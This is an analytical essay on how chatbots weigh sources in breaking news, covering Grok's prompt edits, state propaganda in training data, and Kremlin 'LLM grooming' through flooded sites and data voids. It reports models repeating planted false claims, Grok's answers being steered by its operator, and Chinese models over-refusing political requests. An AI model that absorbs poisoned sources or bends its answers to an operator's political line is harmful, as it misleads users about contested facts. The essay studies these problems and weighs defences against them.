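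The December copy also encourages wide searches of X, including for "real time fast moving events". It tells Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated and has no strict cutoff. Search results can be up to date, but a model's training data always has a cutoff. Anthropic's practice of giving Claude a date is safer, because a model that treats its knowledge as current has less reason to look up today's news.

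### What the changes to Grok did

The best measurement comes from the New York Times, which asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. The questions came from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (New York Times, quoted by FlowingData, 2025).

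The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports how Grok responded when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the sceptical May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but under the early July prompt it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. The evidence had hardly changed in those two months, and neither the evasion nor the later confident claim suggests that Grok had become better at weighing sources.

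The reporters asked the same questions under each prompt, so the prompt changes probably caused the shift. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But each new prompt changed several lines, so the test can't isolate the effect of the line about media bias. It also measured political answers rather than choices between sources. No one seems to have tested whether that line made Grok more likely to favor a government's account over a newspaper's.

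A prompt may also affect some models more than others. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small edit could push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training left it unusually easy to steer, and the same line about the media could have had much less effect on Claude or ChatGPT.

### The rules applied to the shooting

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented shooting at hour 1, when the only sources are the police statement and five copies of it, and at hour 3, after the bystander's video has appeared.

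| Rule | Hour 1 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: match confidence to evidence | Rules out treating the police claim as certain; the discount is left to the model | Rules out siding with the police because of their rank; the video's weight is left to the model |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: do not mislead by implication or omission | Rules out presenting five copies as five confirmations | Rules out leaving out the video |
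| Anthropic and OpenAI: do not dodge controversy | Rules out silence merely because the subject is divisive | The same |
| OpenAI: attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Nearly all attention goes to the police account | Unclear, because the two may point in different directions |
| xAI: search for all parties, assume media viewpoints are biased | Calls for a search for the man's family and witnesses | Probably brings in the video, but provides no way to weigh it |

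The rules give more guidance on how to answer than on what to believe. The rule in the second row comes closest to deciding the case at hour 1, but it works only if the model has noticed that the five articles share a source. A model that misses this could mislead the user without breaking OpenAI's rule on omissions, because it isn't deliberately withholding anything.

OpenAI's proportionality rule is also hard to apply at hour 3, when most pages online still repeat the police account but the video may be better evidence. OpenAI lists both "acceptance" and "evidential support" but doesn't explain what to do when they diverge. For established science, acceptance is useful evidence because many experts have checked the claim. Two hours after five newsrooms copied a press release, acceptance mainly shows that the police spoke first. A model should give acceptance very little weight in breaking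 news, but it would have to infer this itself.

OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The order alone can't determine how to answer at hour 1. Take the earlier illustrative figure of a 66% chance that the man pointed a gun, and suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. The average scores are then:

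flat "yes" = 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 × 2 = 0.64

"probably" = 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 1 = 0.32

The flat "yes" scores higher, so the model would state the police claim as fact. If a confident error loses 6 points instead of 2, the flat "yes" averages −0.72 and "probably" scores higher. The model would then have to be more than 83% sure to drop the hedge. Both sets of scores follow OpenAI's order, but they lead to different answers.

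OpenAI does call for more caution when errors could do serious harm, which supports the larger penalty when a false claim would smear a dead man. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour. This rule suits medical questions better than news, because most people who ask about a distant shooting will not act differently if the answer is uncertain. OpenAI again leaves the model to decide whether they should hesitate before repeating the claim.

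xAI's December line is the only one of these rules that mentions stakeholders, but it tells Grok to include them rather than to discount them. A search for all parties could return the police, their union, the man's brother and an activist. The most useful source might be a stranger who filmed from a bus stop and is not a party at all. Read literally, the line on media bias wouldn't affect the gun claim, which is factual and not a "subjective viewpoint". A model that read it loosely might distrust the newspaper that had verified the video and trust an anonymous post on X that had not.

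### Does any developer have a rule for breaking news?

xAI's July 2025 line on "current events" came close, since it told Grok what to do with a whole class of news questions. Anthropic's instruction to search for deaths and major incidents also came close, but it covers when to search and not whom to believe.

Google's published policy guidelines for the Gemini app list incorrect disaster alerts and false news of ongoing violence among the errors Gemini should avoid. But someone still has to determine which early reports are false. Google also turns off AI Overviews for some developing stories, which is a firmer rule because it prevents the model from answering at all.

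Developers may also give their models rules that they don't publish. Of the major AI companies that The Verge checked in May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few with public system prompts, according to the copy of its article on TechYes. That August, Willison found that OpenAI's GPT-5 followed a hidden system prompt even when he supplied his own, and that it was very hard to get the model to reveal it. If Google, Microsoft and Meta also keep their prompts private, outsiders can't read what those companies tell their assistants about choosing sources. Even Anthropic supplements its constitution with guidelines that it doesn't always publish, and OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may leave out details. The companies also admit that their models don't always follow the published rules.

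### General principles or a list of sources?

A developer could avoid much of this vagueness with a fixed list that ranked, say, courts above police forces and police forces above social media. Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers judgement to such rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and because a model trained on a narrow rule may draw a broader lesson from it. In their example, a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to protect itself instead of the person it is talking to. A model taught always to rank the police first might similarly learn that official status matters more than evidence.

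The invented shooting supports this view, because no single rank for the police would suit both their statement about a road closure and their account of shots fired by their own officer. A ranked list also couldn't include a bystander nobody had heard of an hour earlier. A company that ranked governments by honesty would also face pressure from those it placed near the bottom.

One objection to a rule that asks for reliable sources is that it leaves "reliable" undefined, so a model has to take the meaning from somewhere else, most likely from habits it learned in training. These habits seem to be poor, since the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made almost no use of the information they had about outlets' reliability. A model could cite the police, five newspapers or the video at hour 3, and any of them could pass as a reliable source. An outsider would struggle to show that the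 model had broken the rule, but anyone could check its answer against a list of sources.

Anthropic concedes that clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. It considers them most useful when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Breaking news arguably meets the last two conditions, because repetition sways models too easily and anyone who knows this can flood the web with copies of a claim.

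OpenAI describes its Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a public framework for model behaviour that combines background values with "explicit, legible rules". A rule for breaking news could be explicit without ranking sources. For example, a developer could tell its model to trace each disputed claim to whoever first made it, count repetitions of it as one report, and check whether the original source has a stake in the matter.

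Such a rule would apply equally to a ministry, a newspaper and a dead man's brother, and researchers with access to the search results could check whether the model had followed it. Models would probably also need training to follow it, because when Schuster and colleagues told models to ignore simple repetition, its effect weakened but mostly did not disappear.

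## How do state narratives reach a model's answers?

Governments publish a great deal of text that others copy without attribution, and some of it ends up in models' training data or search results. A model can trace a claim to its origin only if the people who passed it on said where they got it. Governments can also influence developers directly, through laws and contracts.

### State text in training data

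Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on training data in *State media control influences large language models*, which reports six connected studies. They took about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official study app, and searched for long passages from them in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

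Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. People had evidently copied the state's wording widely across the Chinese web, so a developer who blocked every Chinese government and news site would still keep most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave a model the first ten words and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. Their training data probably included the state's phrases.

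To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

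The effect was strongest when the question was in Chinese, which suggested a way to look for it in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time.

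The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The lower a country's press-freedom score, the more pro-government answers in its language tended to be, compared with answers in English.

That result is only a correlation. People who write in a country's language may praise its government for reasons other than state control, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. The main tests also used old models, although the researchers report that they replicated three of the studies with the newest models available at publication. They concede that no single study is decisive but argue that state control best explains all six together. That explanation is convincing for China, because the Llama experiment changed only the training text, but the evidence for the other countries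 is weaker.

A slant in the training data could affect the probability a model gives a government's account before it has any evidence about an event. Suppose a model gives a police account a 50% chance of being true when the question is in English, and 60% when it is in the language of a country with tight media control. With the earlier illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.9, the police statement would raise these figures to 66% and 74%. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions rather than unfolding events, so the real difference could be larger, smaller or absent.

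Developers can remove some state text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian text by topic for its own model. Tilde did this because Russian law punishes some opinions, such as support for gay rights, so Russian text on those topics reflects the state's view far more than what Russians think. The paper also cites the list of Russian state-controlled sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted.

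Filtering by topic can catch copies that filtering by site would miss. But it probably also removes work on the same subjects by independent and exiled Russian writers, who are the most likely to contradict the government in Russian.

### State media in search results

Retrieval matters more than training data for breaking news, because everything the model knows about the event comes from retrieval. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. For the study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and collected 300 answers.

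For each of five topics, ISD wrote a neutral question, a biased one such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and a malicious one that demanded material to support a fixed conclusion. Sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and was the most sensitive to wording. The language of the question made little difference, unlike in the study of training data.

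A chatbot can cite a source without presenting its claims as true. ISD counted citations of official channels as well as of outlets such as RT. The Russian foreign ministry is the right source for what Russia demands in peace talks, and an answer about the obstacles to peace would be worse without it.

In a more troubling case, ChatGPT cited an obscure Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes. It did so in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions, alongside verified sources. A reader who looked at the link would see the Azerbaijani site's name and could mistake RT's claims for independent reporting.

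*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports a much higher rate. It found that 57% of answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited media that FDD considers state-aligned. Every question ended with an instruction to cite sources, which probably raised the number of citations. FDD also counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned propaganda because Qatar's government funds it and the ruling family runs it, although Wikipedia's editors consider it generally reliable. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so the 57% figure would probably be far lower without it.

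FDD found that the Russian state news agency TASS and a network of sites called Pravda appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. In a broader test with NewsGuard, NPR found that chatbots and AI summaries mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results did.

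FDD says state narratives reach models' answers because many Western newspapers use paywalls and block AI crawlers, while state media are free and allow them. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. This explanation is plausible. If it is correct, newspapers that protect their work also make a government's account easier to find. To confirm it, researchers would need to ask a chatbot the same questions before and after a large newspaper opened its site to it.

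Some chatbots also summarise state media on request. Reporters Without Borders asked six of them for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that mentioned the sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). These summaries may break EU rules, but they mislead the user less than the Azerbaijani repost does, because someone who asks for RT's news knows where it comes from.

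### Flooding and data voids

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read the sites, and researchers suspect that their purpose is to reach search engines and training data. Planting text for models to pick up is called LLM grooming.

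In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a rate of only 5%. They argued that the main cause was data voids, which are questions with so few reliable pages that poor ones fill the search results.

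| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | 13: five adapted from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, five about obscure Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from repeated runs in two countries |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

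The two tests found similar citation rates but very different rates of repeating false claims. The choice of claims cannot explain the whole difference. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard and collected 160 answers to them. In the whole study, 21 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 were answers to NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would be 13%.

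The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the chatbots or the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's questions imitated someone trying to produce disinformation, and its ten chatbots included some that Alyukov and colleagues did not test. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting an answer as repeating a claim even when it flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard reported debunking separately, so this could affect only borderline answers. Outsiders can't check how many because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules.

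NewsGuard also has a stake in the result, because it announced the audit alongside a new paid service to protect AI models from such operations. Alyukov and colleagues sell no such product, but they asked only 13 questions, all on one day in April 2025.

Their evidence for data voids is the pattern of citations. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, while none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited one. If the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have appeared in those 96 answers too.

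But a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would target data voids, because a false page has the least competition there. The pattern therefore suggests that flooding has a narrow effect, but it is weak evidence about whether anybody intended it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially.

Other evidence does point to intent. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* describes a Bloomberg report on leaked documents. According to those documents, a Kremlin-linked unit planned or built 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources AI draws on. But such units have reason to exaggerate their success to the officials who pay them.

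A much larger test supports the lower estimates. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for questions based on ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

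Which model did best depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. A company could therefore choose the measure that made its model look best.

Flooding can also make one source look like many. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a test in which the British think tank Demos tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation. The models cited its content through 437 different links. In 16.6% of 3,000 answers they served the operation's aim, and in another 30.9% they discussed its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. Because models tend to favour repeated claims, a network of copies could sway a model more than a single official website, even though the copies add no evidence.

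### Breaking news starts as a data void

In the first hour of an event, there may be almost no reliable pages for a model to find. The rates researchers measure on obscure questions may therefore be a better guide to breaking news than the lower rates for general questions about the war.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which rates websites for disinformation risk, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. It deliberately chose these gaps in coverage, known as data voids. When a claim was contested or false, Claude repeated it in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

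However, GDI counted a claim as repeated even when the model attributed it and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is a more useful comparison than their repetition rates of 70% and 71%.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry had announced on 19 July 2026 that its troops had "liberated" the village, but GDI says this had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and explained that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry. It added that it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or the groups that map the front. Mistral answered "Yes", named the ministry as its source and included no warning.

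Claude's answer would have been reasonable even if Russia had taken the village, because it included who had made the claim and who had not confirmed it. Claude did worse on other questions, so it evidently cannot do this reliably. GDI asked Mistral the same question about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

When GDI excluded 191 of the worst sites from Claude's searches, those sites went from appearing in 30 of 34 matched answers to just one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). This test is too small to prove that blocking is useless, but a claim can easily remain available on sites that no list covers. GDI supplies such lists to advertisers, so its finding deserves some extra weight because it doesn't support GDI's own remedy.

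NPR's test suggests that poor sources affect answers. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. That doesn't prove the sources caused the failures, since a lack of better pages could have caused both. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

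The same thing can happen without any propaganda network. At hour 1 of the invented shooting, a search returns only the police statement and copies of it. A democratic police force that speaks first fills the search results as effectively as a Russian ministry does, although independent reporters will probably publish other accounts much sooner than they would in Russia.

### China's content rules

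China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public-facing services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Companies must register most such services before launch, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 had done so by November 2025.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard requires developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. On paper, a model that refused to discuss politics at all would therefore fail.

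In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Western models, according to CEIAS. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate. The differences shrank for less sensitive questions, and Pan and Xu conclude that technology and markets cannot fully explain them.

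*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept a request the same and changed only the country it concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional place, a difference that a company's general caution would not produce.

Liu and colleagues also compared requests that criticised a government with requests that helped people to organise. Organising had a larger effect on refusals, even when the proposed event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, tolerating many complaints but removing posts that could bring people into the streets. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that could not help anyone to organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers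 refuse too much because a forbidden answer can get them into trouble, while an unnecessary refusal does them little harm.

If the same priorities apply to news, these models will be least helpful during a protest, because reports of where people are gathering also tell others where to join. This is an inference, since neither study used breaking news.

Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. When the questions were in Chinese, the models refused less and deflected more, and deflection is harder to notice. A short answer that describes an explosion and the rescue effort, but leaves out the crowd outside the factory gates, may look complete.

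Some Chinese models also repeat false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten such claims, and the models repeated or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't separate repeating a claim from failing to correct it.

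None of this proves that the rules caused the behaviour. Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design. Liu and colleagues found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. The experiment with country names is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. It still can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of state text in the training data or a developer's guesses about what officials want.

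Restrictions can also reach users outside China. Chinese models that anyone can download treated requests about China differently too. If a developer trains a restriction into a model, every copy has it, including one that a company in Brazil runs on its own computers. A filter on the developer's website affects only people who use that website. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the restrictions came from training or from a filter.

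### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

A government that cannot build a leading model can ask a foreign company to adapt one. In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the president's brother. OpenAI officials said the country's government would use it. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's answers would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The details were not yet settled.

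OpenAI published its policy on such versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the same day. It says localization, meaning adaptation to a country, may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also promises to tell users whenever it leaves something out for legal reasons, and why.

However, OpenAI makes these promises for products that it provides directly to consumers. They clearly cover the ordinary ChatGPT, which will remain available in the UAE, but they don't appear to cover a version that a government runs for its own officials.

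OpenAI forbids anyone, including governments, to use its models to manipulate people, to exclude them selectively or on a large scale, or to weaken their autonomy or their part in civic life. This could be read as banning a chatbot that presents the monarchy's view as neutral fact, on the grounds that it manipulates its users. It could also be read as allowing a government to give its staff an assistant that states government policy. The Model Spec supports the second reading, since it lets developers who build on OpenAI's models override the objectivity rule.

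The difference would matter after, say, an explosion at an Emirati port. If the law banned discussion of the cause, the public ChatGPT should tell the user that it had withheld something. An assistant built to follow the official line could just report the official cause. Civil servants who relied on it might then repeat that account in documents, where other chatbots could later find it.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti expected the UAE to be important to OpenAI's next fundraising round. That is a reason to test the government's version rather than rely on promises about it. If OpenAI and the UAE allowed it, researchers could ask both versions the same questions about Emirati news in Arabic, then compare which facts each included and how it attributed them.

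Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, because dissidents can run downloadable models on their own phones. This may be true of determined users, but most people will probably use whatever model their phone or employer provides. The downloadable Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested also came with restrictions of their own.

### Pressure in democracies

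Democratic governments also try to influence what models say, though usually with weaker tools. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, rules out manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

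In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Developers must provide documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and a way for users to report bad answers. If a developer breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, an agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

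Supporters of the order argue that a government may decide what it buys with public money, and that developers had already put politics into their models. Their best-known example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. After complaints, Google suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people. Supporters can also point out that the order does not regulate private use, and that a developer can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions it gives the model.

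Critics reply that the government cannot be a neutral judge of neutrality. The order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the ideas it associates with DEI. Suppose a federal employee asks about a police shooting in Ferguson. A truthful answer might need to mention that the Justice Department found a pattern of racial bias in the city's police force, but an official could object that the answer promotes a forbidden idea. Critics also worry that a company will change its public model to protect its federal contracts, since maintaining two versions is expensive. That could raise questions under the First Amendment, which limits how far the government can use its spending to control speech.

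The principle of truth-seeking would suit breaking news well if agencies applied it evenly, but an agency may have to judge answers about its own conduct. When ChatGPT contradicted federal officials about the killing of Renee Good, a former Trump aide called the answer "dangerously woke". Under the order, a complaint like that could become an argument about a contract. Finding out whether the order has changed any model's answers would take a comparison of the same questions before and after, like the one the New York Times made for Grok.

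Officials can also pressure developers without buying anything. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Even if such a demand has little chance in court, answering it costs money, and a developer can avoid the next one by making its model more cautious about the president.

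The EU has banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik since March 2022. ISD wants the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots, and recommends that developers either block Russian state sources or label them clearly. FDD wants the US government to require the companies it buys from to be transparent about citations, and wants developers to rank state-controlled media lower.

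When accounts conflict, labelling state sources is better than blocking them. After an air strike, Russia's denial may be part of the story, and a reader who sees "Russia's defence ministry says" can discount it. If the denial is blocked, it may still reach the answer through a site such as the Azerbaijani one, without the label. Somebody would also have to decide which outlets belong on an official list, and the dispute over Al Jazeera shows how much could depend on that decision.

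China's government can keep a service off the market, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse the American order's terms and risk only federal contracts. But government customers are valuable, and the US government has other means of pressure. In June 2026, for example, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. A developer may therefore give an official's complaint more weight than the order requires.

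### Do the answers change what people believe?

There is good evidence that state text reaches models, but much less that this changes anyone's mind. Waight and colleagues worry about the effect on the public but did not measure it. Many experiments have found that chatbots can persuade people, but usually the model was deliberately arguing for a position. A slightly more favourable description of a government may have a smaller effect, or none.

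Waight and colleagues worry that a model can separate a claim from its source. Viewers of Russian state television know who is speaking, but someone who reads only that Russia has taken Volnoye can't tell where the claim came from. An experiment could test the effect of removing the source by showing some people the claim with the ministry's name and others the claim alone, then asking both groups a week later whether they believed it.

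FDD fears instead that people will follow the links to state media, where it found material more extreme than the chatbot's answer. Few people say they regularly click through to sources, so this risk probably affects fewer readers than a missing attribution does.

Researchers also don't know how often ordinary users receive such answers. Alyukov and colleagues point out that somebody has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. If one news question in 1,000 concerned a data void and a model stated the false claim as fact a third of the time, one answer in 3,000 would be affected. Any one reader would rarely see such an answer, but there could be many a day. The share could be much higher in the first hour of a major event, when many people ask about the same data void at once. AI companies could settle the question by publishing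 aggregated data on what people ask.

Exaggerating the danger can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues warn that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive laws. A reader who dismisses every chatbot answer as Russian propaganda is no better at weighing a police statement than one who believes every answer.

The effect on beliefs also depends on what people would have read or watched otherwise. Waight and colleagues compared answers in a country's own language with answers in English, but somebody in Turkmenistan who speaks no English would mostly turn to Turkmen state television. A chatbot that is more favourable to the government in Turkmen than in English could still be less favourable than state television, and might even make its users more sceptical of the government.

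## What should the assistant's answer say when accounts conflict?

When accounts conflict, an assistant can lead with the official account, list every account with attribution but no judgement, state the best-supported account with reasons and a level of confidence, or decline to answer and point the user to live coverage. Each policy works well for some claims and badly for others, so an assistant should choose claim by claim.

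### The EBU and BBC criteria

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study of chatbot errors, says that a good answer to a news question needs accuracy, context, a clear line between fact and opinion, and sourcing. Providing context includes conveying accurately how certain each statement is. Good sourcing includes disclosing a source's affiliations. Perplexity failed to do this when it quoted a "commentator" on the Ukrainian president's clothes without saying that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

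"He pointed a gun" is hard to classify as fact or opinion because it is a factual claim that nobody has established. Yezza and colleagues classify a similar case as opinion, in which Copilot wrote that US tariffs were equivalent to those of America's trading partners, a White House claim that several economists had refuted. The answer should treat a disputed claim about a shooting as it would an opinion and attribute it to whoever made it.

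The criteria don't determine which policy to choose. Each policy, taken too far, leads to one of the failures that Yezza and colleagues list: an official claim stated as fact, false balance, an overconfident tone, or a refusal to answer a legitimate question.

### Four policies

In the first hour, the authority may be the only source with people at the scene, and users may have to act on what it says. An assistant that always leads with the official account also follows a predictable rule, so nobody can accuse it of picking the side it likes. This policy would have helped counter the false names in Southport and Sydney. Its weakness is that the authority gets the first word even when its own conduct is in question. Someone who read only one sentence about the invented shooting would get only the police version. The words "police say" give some warning, but many readers trust the police, and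 they wouldn't learn from those words that a police officer fired the shots.

An answer that lists every account and attributes each one stays true even if some accounts prove false. "Police said he pointed a gun" is still true on day 3, whatever the man was holding. Listing also leaves the judgement to users, which is useful because models do it badly, since repetition can sway them more than evidence. But no answer can include every account, so the model still has to choose, and a list gives a baseless claim the same standing as a well-supported one. The best way to address this is to add how each source could know and what stake it has. Descriptions such as "police, whose officer fired" and "a woman who filmed from across the street" help users weigh the accounts without the model giving a verdict.

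The case for stating the best-supported account is that it answers the user's question, such as whether a man was armed. The assistant has just read a dozen pages that the user probably won't open. If those pages clearly favour one account, an answer that hides this is less useful and may mislead. However, models can sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more questions right than the free versions but also made more errors, mainly because they gave definite wrong answers instead of declining.

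Those versions are old now, but the objection still applies to any model that weighs sources badly. One reply is to require the model to give reasons. A reader can check "a video seems to show a phone" but not "he was probably unarmed". This helps even if the model can't reliably tell which page influenced its answer, because the reader can still judge the stated reason.

Declining makes sense when it is too early to say. Editors can correct a live page, but a chatbot user may never see the correction, so declining avoids leaving them with a rumour. *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Microsoft was sending Copilot's election questions to Bing search "out of an abundance of caution". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that chatbots became more prone to amplify falsehoods in breaking news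 once they abandoned such caution.

But the live page may carry the same police statement, and many users won't open it. Copilot also tended to have correct information fastest in the 2024 article's tests, so Microsoft may have sent some people from a good answer to a worse one. Copilot also told Norway's public broadcaster that the Frosta case, one of the country's biggest news stories, was "off-limits". The case concerns allegations that a doctor abused patients. An assistant can avoid most of this harm by declining to settle a specific claim instead of declining the whole topic. It can say where the shooting happened and which roads are closed, and add that it can't yet tell what the man was holding.

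### Should one company decide what is true?

A model that weighs evidence for its users makes one company the arbiter of facts for many people. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, as Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Anyone can compare a newspaper's mistaken story with those of its rivals, which may have got it right, but a model may repeat the same error to everyone who asks, in private conversations that no rival editor sees. Officials who want a particular verdict also need to pressure only a few companies.

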